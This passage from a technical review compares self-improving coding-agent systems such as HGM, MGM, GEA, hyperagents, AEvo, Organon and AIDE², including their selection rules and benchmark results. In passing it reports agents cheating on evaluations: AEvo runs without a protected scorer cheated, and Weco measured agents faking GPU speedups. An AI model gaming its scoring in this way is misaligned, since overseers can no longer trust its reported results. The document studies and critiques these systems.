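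Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, call this gap the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. Their system, HGM, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, also found a mismatch when they had agents from four pools produce new versions. The highest-scoring agent in a pool never gave the largest average improvement.

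### Rating an agent by its descendants

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. HGM applies the idea to agents, with C(a) for the clade of agent a. The clade-level metaproductivity (CMP) of a is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the run ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], over all a′ in C(a) at the end of the run,

where U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. This is an expected value because most of the clade does not exist yet.

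Wang and colleagues prove that knowing the true CMP would be enough to make the Gödel machine's decisions in a simplified setting where only the final agent's score counts, tests are repeatable, each edit uses one unit of a fixed budget, and proofs use none. The Gödel machine continues from either the parent or the child, so every agent it can still reach descends from the one it keeps. The CMP of each option therefore equals the expected result of choosing it. HGM only estimates CMP, so the proof does not guarantee that it would make the same decisions.

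The estimate pools all the tests that the clade has taken so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in C(a) / (passes + failures in C(a)).

This estimate is an average, while the definition of CMP uses a maximum. A clade with one excellent agent and four poor ones has a high CMP but would get a low estimate if all five had taken the same number of tests. HGM reduces this problem by giving more tests to agents that do well, so they count for more in the average.

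In the following invented tree, every agent has taken 20 tests:

| Agent | Parent | Own score (%) | Passes in the clade | Estimated CMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | none | 40 | 65 of 140 | 46 |
| A | Seed | 60 | 26 of 60 | 43 |
| B | Seed | 45 | 31 of 60 | 52 |
| A1 | A | 30 | 6 of 20 | 30 |
| A2 | A | 40 | 8 of 20 | 40 |
| B1 | B | 55 | 11 of 20 | 55 |
| B2 | B | 55 | 11 of 20 | 55 |

Version A has the highest score, but both of its children score much lower than it does. Version B scores 15 points lower than A, but both of its children improved on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would choose A about twice as often as B, while HGM rates B above A.

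B1 and B2 have even higher estimates than B. An agent's estimate averages its own score with the results of its children's clades, so if the agent scores below its estimate, at least one child's clade must have a higher estimate. A weak ancestor can therefore have a higher estimate than a strong scorer from another branch, but never the highest in the tree. In practice, the rule mostly moves edits from A's branch to B's.

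### New versions or more tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version right after creating it, and even a child that fails its first nine tasks gets a tenth. HGM treats creating and testing as separate actions. It creates a new agent whenever

N^0.6 ≥ number of agents in the tree,

where N is the number of tests so far, and otherwise runs one more test of one agent on one task. The rule allows eight agents after 32 tests and about 55 after 800. The average number of tests per agent thus grows from four to about 15.

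To pick a parent, HGM uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures)),

which covers the success rates that fit the clade's results, and it edits the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes wins despite a mediocre record. The factor τ is the total budget divided by what remains of it. As τ grows, the distributions narrow and the choice depends less on chance. In the tree above, B's draw would beat A's about 82% of the time at the start of a run, and 96% of the time with a quarter of the budget left.

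HGM chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses only each agent's own results. At the end, it returns the agent whose score is highest by a cautious estimate, the low end of the range consistent with its test results. It is therefore unlikely to return an agent that has passed its only two tests.

Testing agents on different tasks adds noise to their scores. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, object that an agent can score well in HGM just because it was given easier tasks. Wang and colleagues noticed that new agents also look too good at first because easy tasks finish sooner, a bias that fades only after about 50 tests. Most agents in an 800-test run take fewer than that.

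### How well the estimate predicts

Wang and colleagues checked each system's selection signal after its run ended. For every agent, they took the best score among its descendants as the true outcome and correlated it with the signal. For SICA and the DGM, the signal is the agent's own score. The weighted figures count predictions more heavily when they are based on more tests.

| Correlation | SICA | DGM | HGM |
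|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

HGM's estimate predicts better in every row. The researchers left out the agent's own tests and the whole child branch containing its best descendant, so that the answer would not leak into the prediction.

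But that precaution means the check works only for agents with at least two child branches. It shows that one branch of a family predicts another, which doesn't help in judging a new agent with no descendants. The three correlations also come from three different trees. Noise alone would weaken the link between a score and later success, so the low figures for SICA and the DGM do not prove that agents that code well produce poor descendants. Part of HGM's advantage may come from pooling more tests.

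### Scores and computing time

In the main comparison, each system had 800 tests and started from the same seed agent. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen3-Coder model wrote the edits and a smaller one solved the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench (%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot (%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 40.0 | none | 20.3 | none |
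| SICA | 50.0 | run failed | 25.4 | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, which would make the lead there two tasks as well. Each system was run only once, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance. SICA's SWE-bench score comes from less than half the budget, because after 360 tests its prompts kept exceeding the length the model could process.

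The savings in computing time are much larger, at 2.4 times on SWE-bench and 6.9 times on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues attribute them to HGM's ability to create and test agents in parallel, with each processor starting a new job as soon as it finishes the last. HGM and the DGM both ran 800 tests, so the savings do not come from running fewer. A search that picked parents by their own scores could probably be parallelized in much the same way.

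In a larger run, HGM used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, enough for about 220 agents, and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the 207 tasks of SWE-bench Lite that the search had not used, the winning agent solved 40.1% with GPT-5 mini, compared with 34.8% for its seed. The hand-built SWE-agent solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the winning agent. The winning agent also worked with the larger GPT-5. The gain on unseen tasks is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about the selection rule because there was no DGM run of this size for comparison.

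### Edits based on comparisons

HGM changes which agent gets edited, but each edit still starts from one failed attempt at one task. Such a failure may reveal a weakness in the scaffold or only a quirk of the task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep HGM's selection rule and give the agent more evidence for the edit. Their system (MGM) has three kinds of edit:

- Clonal mutation is the usual kind, based on one failed attempt.
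- Reaction-norm mutation shows the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, at least one of them failed, and instructs it to look for a shared pattern.
- Cross-lineage hybridization compares two agents from different branches on the same task. If one solved it, the other studies the successful attempt and adapts the useful behavior to its own code. If both failed, the system edits the stronger one.

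When all three are possible, MGM picks the first option 10% of the time and each of the other two 45%. The attempts are already in the archive, so the comparisons need no extra tests. In one run, a branch learned to match exactly the function names, expected values and error messages that tests require, then solved a JavaScript exercise about chess queens. A second branch had failed that exercise, but its hybrid child studied the successful attempt and solved the exercise too.

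Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for comparing attempts. Suppose a scaffold has 100 parts, each task depends on five of them, and a single faulty part causes a failure. After one failed attempt, any of the five parts could be at fault, so a guess is right 20% of the time. If the same fault causes a second task to fail, the faulty part must be one that both tasks use. The two tasks share 1 + 4²/99 ≈ 1.16 parts on average, so a guess among the shared parts is right at least 86% of the time.

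The argument holds only if the two failures have the same cause and the model can recognize it. Whether models can recognize a shared cause is uncertain, because Rong He found that the DGM's edits fixed the failure that prompted them no more often than chance. Liu and colleagues did not report a similar test for MGM.

Each search used 200 tests and created 24 new agents, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the base model. The last two rows show how the Polyglot winners did on benchmarks that their search never used:

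| Test | Seed agent (%) | HGM (%) | MGM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The Polyglot winner also solved 93.3% of the full benchmark, so its score on the subset was not due to which tasks the subset contained. It is very likely the better agent, since it solved 49 of 120 tasks on the two unseen benchmarks together, compared with 34 for HGM's winner and 35 for the seed.

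Whether MGM is the better method is less certain, because each result again comes from a single run. HGM chose its Polyglot winner based on only 14 tests, so it may have missed a better agent in its tree. MGM reached 79.7% on Polyglot without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization, while HGM, which has neither, reached 77.9%. Each kind of edit alone therefore made little difference, but the two together added 15 points. They may complement each other, or the run with both may have been lucky.

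### Pooling experience between branches

In the DGM, an agent can use only what its own ancestors discovered. If one branch invents a good search tool and another a good editing tool, no agent has both until one of the branches reinvents the other's tool. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by evolving agents in groups. Its system, GEA, picks two parents per iteration and gives both the same pool of evidence. The pool contains each parent's past code changes and its attempt at a task it failed, with the log and the result. Each parent then writes its own child.

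GEA chooses the two agents with the highest value of

score × √novelty.

Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of its four most similar neighbors. An agent's priority is its score multiplied by the square root of its novelty. An agent with a score of 40% and a novelty of 0.36 gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so it would rank ahead of one with a score of 50% and a novelty of 0.16, which gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The square root keeps novelty from outweighing performance too easily.

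Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own version of the DGM, which creates one child per iteration and so ran for twice as many iterations. Each method produced 60 agents on SWE-bench, at about $13,000 per run, and 40 on Polyglot, at about $1,500 per run. GEA rose from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench, where the DGM version reached 56.7%, and from 38.2% to 88.3% on Polyglot, where the DGM version reached 68.3%.

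The base model changed during both runs, so these curves do not show what a frozen model can achieve. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the edits and solved the tasks at first, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 took over for the last third of the SWE-bench run and the second half of the Polyglot run. This change is a simpler explanation for GEA's faster improvement in the middle and late stages than the one Weng and colleagues suggest, which is that GEA had accumulated more diverse ideas to combine. With Sonnet 4.5, the plain mini-SWE-agent solves 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified without any evolution, almost exactly GEA's final score.

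The DGM version changed models at the same points, so comparing the two systems is fairer than judging either by its own curve. But the comparison is still flawed, because the two winners were apparently tested on different sets of tasks. The 56.7% score matches 34 of 60 tasks but no whole number out of 500, while 71.0% matches 355 of 500 but no whole number out of 60.

The evidence that ideas spread between branches is better. Of nine important tool changes, GEA's best agent had eight and the DGM version's best agent had five. The four it lacked had appeared in other branches of the DGM version's tree. GEA's best agent also drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the DGM version's, but a system with two parents per iteration would have a higher count even if the sharing were useless.

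*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes another way to combine ideas. Its system makes several children of the same parent and merges their useful mechanisms into the next version, without using task scores to choose between them.

### A higher level, or the same level sooner

A frozen model's ceiling does not depend on how the search picks parents. Better selection can bring a search closer to that ceiling or get it there sooner. A comparison at a fixed budget can't distinguish these two effects, because the lower-scoring search might have caught up if it had run longer.

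HGM's results mainly support the claim that it finds good agents sooner, and only when measured in computing time. After the same number of tests, its scores were barely higher than the DGM's. Fu and colleagues' own system, SIFT, helps separate the causes of such a speedup. It also creates and tests agents in parallel, but it uses a language model to compare the complete code of two agents and pick the better one. SIFT ranks agents from these comparisons, so it can modify a promising agent before its tests finish. A comparison costs about 4 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6. Across five runs, most of the speedup came from working in parallel, and a smaller part came from the early comparisons.

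The judge may also have raised the final score. Starting from the DGM's seed agent, with o3-mini solving the tasks, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark within 30 edits, and three repeat runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The DGM had reached 30.7% after 80 iterations, though with a different model writing the edits. SIFT without a judge, a closer comparison, reached 29.8% in a single run. The repeat runs with the judge make the gain more credible than HGM's, which rests on one run of each system. But the judge was GPT-5.4, a far stronger model than o3-mini, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge of good agent design. With the weaker GPT-5 mini as judge, SIFT scored 31.6%, only four tasks better than with no judge.

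SIFT's judge also helped pick the final agent. In a search on Terminal-Bench, the agent with the best search score solved 19 of 50 tasks but only 28.1% of the full benchmark, slightly less than the seed's 29.2%. The judge's top choice solved 18 of the 50 tasks and 36.7% of the full benchmark. The judge had found that the top scorer's main new feature was switched off by default. A search can therefore create a better agent but return a worse one because of the final selection rather than the choice of parents.

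Two further systems each improved on a baseline by adding other signals. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents, and its coding agents outperformed an HGM-based baseline on two benchmarks. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), the system predicts the effect of an edit before making it. In a typical run, this raised the average score of all new versions on ten preliminary tasks from 17.0% to 29.5%, so the gain was not limited to the best version.

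MGM's higher scores after 200 tests could mean either a higher final level or faster progress. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, MGM got closer to the perfect scaffold than HGM did, and faster, but only under the assumption that comparisons lead to better repairs. Without that assumption, the two performed about the same. Every simulated method could reach the same perfect scaffold, so a gap at the end of the budget does not mean the slower method has stopped improving.

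None of these teams ran the weaker method until its scores stopped improving. If the DGM could match HGM's 56.7% with another 400 tests, HGM's only advantage would be speed. Those 400 tests would take about 600 CPU-hours at the rate of the DGM's first 800.

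## Making the improvement procedure editable

Better parent selection doesn't change how agents are edited. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 works from the same handwritten instructions in iteration 80 as in iteration 1. Several systems from 2026 let an agent rewrite such instructions, or the search procedure around them, during the run. If this works, the search should get better at finding improvements as it runs.

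### Two claims and a test

A rising score curve is evidence that an agent is getting better at its tasks, but not that it is getting better at producing further improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that the first leads to the second, but Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between them, even among coding agents. Outside programming, the two abilities are even less related. *Hyperagents* gives the example of a poetry-writing agent, which would not get better at rewriting its own code by writing better poems.

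To test the second claim, researchers can take the editor from the start of a run and the editor from a late version, and give both the same starting agent, base model, tasks and number of edits. *Hyperagents* defines a measure for this, improvement@k. For a meta-agent M and a starting task agent A,

imp@k(M, A) = test score of the best agent M produces from A in k edits − test score of A.

M stays fixed during the test, and a separate set of validation tasks determines which of its agents counts as the best.

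Suppose the early and late editors each start with the same agent, which scores 20%. The early editor raises its score to 30% and the late editor raises it to 45%, so the late editor is better by 15 points. In an ordinary run, however, the late editor would have worked on a late agent, perhaps raising its score from 50% to 55%. It would then look like the worse editor because the late agent had less room to improve. The tasks should also be new to both editors, since the late one could otherwise copy a solution from its own history. STOP came close to this test when its improved improver beat the seed improver on five new tasks, but the improved one had three times as many candidate programs to choose from.

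### A program that contains its own editor

A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which solves tasks, and a meta-agent, which modifies the program. The meta-agent can edit any of the code, including its own. *Hyperagents* adds this idea to the Darwin Gödel Machine and calls the result DGM-H.

The first hyperagent is simple. Its task agent sends the task to the base model once and returns the answer. Its meta-agent has a shell and a file editor, and it receives the locations of the code and all earlier results, along with the number of iterations left. A one-sentence instruction permits the meta-agent to change any part of the code. The design no longer includes the separate step in which o1 diagnoses a failure and proposes an improvement.

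In each iteration, a parent from the archive writes a modified copy of itself. If the parent changes only the task agent, the child edits the way its parent did. If the parent also changes the meta-agent, for example by adding a file that records which edits failed, the child uses the new procedure when it becomes a parent. Such an edit may help the child's descendants even if it doesn't improve the child's own score.

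The agent cannot change the base model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of iterations. In the main experiments it also cannot change how the outer program picks parents. The selection formula is close to the original, except that the midpoint of its S-curve is the average score of the three best agents so far instead of a fixed 50%. The search therefore still favors the best agents once many agents score well above 50%.

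### Coding, paper review and robots

On Polyglot, DGM-H did about as well as the original system. In five runs of 80 iterations, its median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The original system reached 38.0% and 30.7%, respectively. The editable procedure gave no advantage in programming, though it replaced a proposal step that people had designed for programming.

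The other experiments combined two unrelated tasks in one run of 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behavior while the robot learns. During the search, the robot had to learn to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new function that gets the robot's torso as high as possible. The table shows the median test scores of five runs:

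| Version | Paper review (%) | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Original DGM, adapted by hand | 59.0 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta-agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full DGM-H | 71.0 | 0.372 |
| Hand-made solution | 63.0 | 0.348 |

The initial agent scores zero in paper review because its answers are not in the format that the scoring program expects, so the zeros do not show that the base model cannot judge papers. Most runs with a fixed meta-agent never corrected the format. Guessing in a valid format would score about 50%, since about half of the papers were accepted, so most of the 71-point gap between the full system and the fixed meta-agent comes from learning to give a valid answer. The failure probably lowered the robot scores too, because an agent that fails the short first test in either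 task does not get the full test in the other.

*Hyperagents* reports that the full system significantly outperformed both reduced versions and the original DGM. With five runs, the test it used can reach significance only if one method wins all five pairings, so these differences are at least consistent across runs.

The DGM adapted by hand is a more demanding comparison. Its proposal step also stays fixed, but people had rewritten it for the two new tasks. DGM-H had higher medians, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the robot test, DGM-H's agents almost always found reward functions that make the robot jump, while many agents from the adapted DGM found ones that only made it stand tall. The results show that an editable procedure can do the work of a person who adapts the system to a new field, but not that it does this work better.

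### Moving the editor to a new field

The transfer experiment comes closest to the test described above. The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on papers and robots, chosen for how much its descendants had improved. They then had it build agents for a task it had never seen, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also transferred its two parts separately:

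| Meta-agent | Starting task agent | Gain after 50 edits (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| Initial | Transferred | 10 | 0 to 56 |
| Transferred | Initial | 62 | 55 to 66 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 63 | 54 to 63 |

With the same initial task agent and 50 edits, early editors typically gained nothing, while late editors gained 62 points. The late editors had added records of past scores and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one stored note, the meta-agent wrote that its latest version accepted 94% of papers because of an overcorrection one version earlier, and it planned stricter criteria. Editors from the hand-adapted DGM, by contrast, gained nothing on math grading.

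This is good evidence that the editor improved, but from a very low starting point. The initial grading agent also scores zero because of its answer format, so an editor could gain many points just by fixing that. The early editor, with its one-sentence instruction, usually failed to do so in 50 attempts, though a person could have done it in minutes. Starting both editors from an agent that already gives valid answers would be more informative.

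*Hyperagents* reports half of that experiment. A transferred meta-agent started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-built grader, and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1% in 200 iterations. There was no matching run with the initial meta-agent, which might have produced the same gain.

A longer comparison suggests that the better editor mainly saves time. After 200 iterations of editing themselves, hyperagents with a transferred start reached 64.0% and those that began from scratch reached 61.0%, which is not a significant difference. The untrained hyperagents had apparently learned most of what the others started with. The paper suggests that gains may accumulate from run to run, but states that it does not establish self-accelerating improvement.

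### An outside editor for a stalled search

In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe AEvo, which keeps the editor outside the program it edits. AEvo alternates between two phases. In the first, a meta-agent reads the record of earlier attempts, including their scores, costs and failures, then edits the search procedure and decides how many iterations it gets. In the second, the new procedure runs on its own until the meta-agent's next turn.

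The meta-agent might change how the search picks parents or what feedback it passes on. In a second variant, a general coding agent runs the search, and the meta-agent edits that agent's goals, notes and tools. In one run on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the search stopped improving after three revisions. The fourth revision dropped outdated feedback and sampled more varied answers, which produced a better agent. The next two revisions made the results worse. The meta-agent is an ordinary coding agent, Codex or Claude Code, with handwritten instructions that stay the same throughout.

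The longest run used a task from Anthropic's hiring process, in which the goal is to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. The table gives the best of three runs of up to 100 iterations, with the iteration that produced it in brackets:

| Method | With GPT-5.4 (cycles) | With Claude Opus 4.7 (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| AEvo, coding-agent variant | 1,138 (99) | 1,519 (55) |
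| Coding agent alone | 1,667 (4) | 1,615 (97) |
| OpenEvolve | 2,464 (100) | 2,411 (99) |
| Hyperagents | 3,015 (98) | 7,086 (86) |

Zhang and colleagues write that hyperagents and OpenEvolve, a search program with a fixed procedure, tend to level off once their strategy stops producing useful candidates. Yet all four of these runs found their best program in the last 15 iterations, so they had slowed but not stopped improving. Codex, the coding agent used with GPT-5.4, did level off after only four iterations. But coding agents often quit early, and the rules also ended any run after 25 iterations without progress. AEvo's lead over Codex may therefore come partly from running longer.

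The researchers then extended the AEvo run from 100 to 200 iterations, which improved the result by 1.5%, from 1,138 to 1,121 cycles. By then the curve had nearly flattened. None of the other methods was run for a second 100 iterations, so it is unknown whether they would have gained less.

On two standard benchmarks, AEvo beat five other search methods at about three times their cost. It scored 53.8% on Terminal-Bench and 47.0% on ARC-AGI-2, where the best scores among the other methods were 44.3% and 36.0%. AEvo also plateaued, reaching its best score in round 7 of 20 on Terminal-Bench and round 12 of 20 on ARC-AGI-2.

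Two further experiments on the processor task each removed one part of the system. Without the handwritten instructions for the meta-agent, the three runs reached only 1,407 to 2,379 cycles. Without the protected scoring program, one run reached 1,167 cycles and the other two cheated. Neither experiment removed only the meta-agent's ability to edit the procedure, so it is unclear how much those edits contributed.

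### Plateaus that ended after a revision

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, describe an agent that revises its own search while working on a single problem. It has 100 attempts to write a better program. Between batches of attempts, it can change how it picks parent programs, which candidates it keeps, how it instructs its helper agents and what it measures. It keeps all earlier candidates when it makes a change, and it can withdraw a change that does not help.

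Across 21 tasks, Organon made between 2 and 22 revisions per run, with a median of 11. Four long plateaus ended after particular changes:

| Task | Length of plateau (attempts) | Change before the next advance | Ahead of other methods at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles into a square | 17 | Gave helpers the best arrangement as checked numbers | No |
| Planning a cleaning route | 20 | Picked parents other than the stalled leader | Yes |
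| Placing 11 points in a triangle | 35 | Matched each candidate's computing time to its parent's | No |
| Minimizing an autocorrelation | 41 | Showed helpers the code of strong rival candidates | Yes |

Some of these changes address a specific obstacle. In circle packing, the results of the best programs depended on how fast they ran, so a helper that copied the code often failed to reproduce the arrangement. Storing the circles' positions as numbers solved this, and the sum of the radii rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353. Two competing methods still scored slightly higher with the same model and number of attempts, so the plateau was specific to Organon's search.

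A new record soon after a revision is weak evidence that the revision caused it, because with about one revision for every nine attempts, almost any record will come soon after one. The autocorrelation run had ten revisions, and several of them probably fell within its 41-attempt plateau without ending it. In Cloudcast, a task about cheap data transfers between cloud providers, the best result came at attempt 24, and no later attempt improved on it.

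Ahmed and colleagues also report that on 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the total gain came after the first revision. But that revision typically came after only four attempts, when nearly all of the run was still to come. They ran each task once and do not claim that any particular revision caused the progress that followed.

The comparison with other methods is stronger evidence that the approach works overall. Organon had the best score on each of ten programming-contest problems, and its average was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, which can revise only certain parts of its search. These results don't show that Organon got better at making improvements during a run. It starts every task with its original setup, and nobody has compared that setup with its final one on the same new problem. Its revisions can also do harm. In one task, a faulty rule kept the five weakest candidates and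 threw out the one that eventually led to the winner. A later correction restored that candidate.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

The company Weco did run a test of this kind on AIDE², its system for improving agents that do AI research. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving another agent's prompts, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The research agent sees only a public score. Whether the new version replaces the old one depends on a private score on other data, which makes it harder for a version to be adopted by exploiting the public score.

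According to Weco's own account, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites. Seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, set a new best score, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The number of versions AIDE² accepted is no evidence that its improvements build on each other, because chance alone would produce about as many records. If 100 versions had scores in random order, with no version building on another, about four versions after the first would set a new record on average. AIDE² had seven successive records in this run and two and four accepted rewrites in two further runs, an average of 4.3.

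The results on unseen tasks are more convincing. Weco tested the versions from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks not used in the search: programming contests, machine learning competitions, research code and a weather model. Both versions beat the starting agent on all four, and version 85 matched or beat the engineers' agent on each. But version 47 did better than version 85 on the machine learning competitions and the weather model, even though the search score kept rising between those steps. Much of the improvement that transfers to new tasks may therefore have come in the first half of the run.

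Weco also measured how often the agents cheated when speeding up code for graphics chips, producing speedups that vanished in real use. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. With 38 test cases, version 85 and the engineers' agent differ by only three cases.

In the main run, the engineers' agent wrote all the rewrites. The research agent improved but never edited itself, so the run could not show whether it had become better at improving agents. Weco tested this in a separate experiment it calls the ignition test. Every run started from version 47. Version 47 also wrote the rewrites in three runs, and the engineers' agent wrote them in three others. After 50 steps, the average best score was 0.780 with version 47 as the editor and 0.782 with the engineers' agent.

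Version 47 got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* calls this inconclusive evidence that version 47 is the faster improver. Each agent had three runs, and if the two were equally fast, all three of version 47's runs would still beat all three of the other agent's by chance one time in 20. Both editors also finished near the main run's score of 0.778, so the scores may have been approaching a limit that does not depend on the editor.

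The comparison also gives little evidence of how much version 47 had improved on the agent it descended from. Version 47 may well be a much better editor than that ancestor, but it competed against an agent that people had built, and Weco did not put the ancestor in the outer loop.

In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes a scale of self-improvement that Weco published in July. At Level 1, self-improvement is more cost-effective than human development. At Level 2, the improved agent is also better at making improvements, and at Level 3, progress speeds up on a constant budget. Weco claims only Level 1 for AIDE².

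### Passing once and speeding up

Of these four systems, only hyperagents pass the test, and only in one new field, where the comparison was a very weak early editor. A version of the test gave no clear result for AIDE². AEvo and Organon show that a search can keep finding better results when something revises it as it runs, but not that the reviser improves. Wen likewise concludes in a September 2026 survey of the field that systems have improved how they produce later updates only "in limited settings".

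Even a clear pass on the ignition test would not show that improvement accelerates. An editor could get better once, for example by learning to keep notes, and then stay at that level. To detect acceleration, researchers would have to test editors from several points of a run, such as versions 0, 50 and 100, on the same starting agent. If version 100 beat version 50 by as much as version 50 beat version 0, the ability to improve would still be growing. At the pace of Weco's main run, the 300 steps of the ignition test would take 24 days if run one after another, and each additional editor would add 12 days.

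## What the discovered designs contain

Most of what self-rewriting agents add to their scaffolds would look familiar to a programmer. They write better tools for viewing and editing files, checks on finished work, and loops that try a task several times and pick the best result. Which of these they add depends on the task. Coding agents mainly need to handle files, while an agent that answers questions has none, so its edits change how it queries the base model and uses the answers.

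### Editing and finding code

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) both started with an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files, which makes small changes slow and risky. According to *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, SICA quickly wrote "smart" editing tools. Some apply a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add, and others replace a given range of lines.

Both seed agents could technically already edit part of a file, because they had a shell and commands such as sed can change single lines. The description of the DGM's shell tool included an example command for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file. But to edit through the shell, the model has to come up with a suitable command and get the syntax right, and the command can fail without warning. A dedicated tool avoids these problems.

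SICA added a tool for finding definitions at iteration 9. A text search for a function called "load" returns every line that contains the word, including comments. SICA's tool instead parses the Python code into a syntax tree, which shows the role of each part of the program, and looks for the place that defines the name. This suited the tests well, since most of the code was in Python and one benchmark consisted of exactly this task, but the score on that benchmark only rose from 33% to 40%. The researchers blame the low scores on poor data, such as names from external libraries that were not installed.

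### Six edits from 20% to 50%

The DGM's winning agent on SWE-bench is six edits away from the seed. Zhang and colleagues print the code of all six edits but give scores for only three of the seven versions:

| Edit | What it added | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Shell and whole-file editor | 20.0 |
| 1 | Check for empty or test-only solutions, with up to three attempts | not given |
| 2 | Viewing a range of lines | not given |
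| 3 | Replacing one passage in a file | 40.5 |
| 4 | Summary of the conversation when it gets too long | not given |
| 5 | Up to three solutions and a judge to choose between them | not given |
| 6 | Earlier solutions and their test results shown to later attempts | 50.0 |

Edit 1 checks which files the agent changed. If it changed none, or only tests, the scaffold resets the project and starts over with a note about what went wrong. The check identifies tests by the start or end of the file path. This works for Django, which keeps its tests in a top-level folder, but misses most tests in Astropy, which are in subfolders. The flaw probably had little effect, because most of the 200 tasks come from Django.

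Edit 2 lets the agent view only the lines it needs. Edit 3 replaces the command for overwriting a file with one that swaps an old passage for a new one. The new command makes the swap only if the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise, it returns an error and leaves the file unchanged.

In the seed, a conversation that grew too long for the model caused an error. After edit 4, the scaffold has the model summarize everything except the last two messages and then continues.

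With edit 5, the agent makes up to three attempts instead of stopping at its first valid solution, and it runs the project's regression tests on each valid solution. A language model then compares the solutions and picks one. With edit 6, each new attempt starts with the earlier solutions and their test results. The agent then picks the solution with the best test score and uses the language model only to break ties.

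The first three edits added 20.5 points and the last three added 9.5. If the DGM numbered its versions in order, version 24, which scored 40.5%, came from iteration 24, and about two-thirds of the gain came in the first 30% of the run. The missing scores make it impossible to tell how much each edit added. The lineage's score dipped at iteration 4, probably because of edit 1 or 2, and again at iteration 56, probably because of edit 4 or 5.

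### One feature, two implementations

Version 6, on another branch, also let the agent edit part of a file, but it scored only 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues use this version to show that the same intended feature can give very different results depending on how an agent implements it.

Version 6 has serious weaknesses in its code. One of its editing modes replaces every occurrence of a piece of text, so changing 42 to 100 would also turn 1420 into 11000. The tool in version 24 would return an error if 42 occurred more than once. Version 6 also compares the file before and after certain edits, and rejects the edit if the first or last three lines have changed too much. This was meant as a safeguard, but its formula would also reject ordinary edits, such as adding "from pathlib import Path" above the lines "import os", "import sys" and "import re".

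The two scores are still not a fair comparison of the tools. Version 24's parent already had edits 1 and 2, while version 6's parent still had the seed's editing tool, which could not view a range of lines. The scores also came from different numbers of tasks, since 23.3% matches 14 of 60 and 40.5% matches 81 of 200. Testing both tools in the same agent on the same tasks would show how much the implementation matters.

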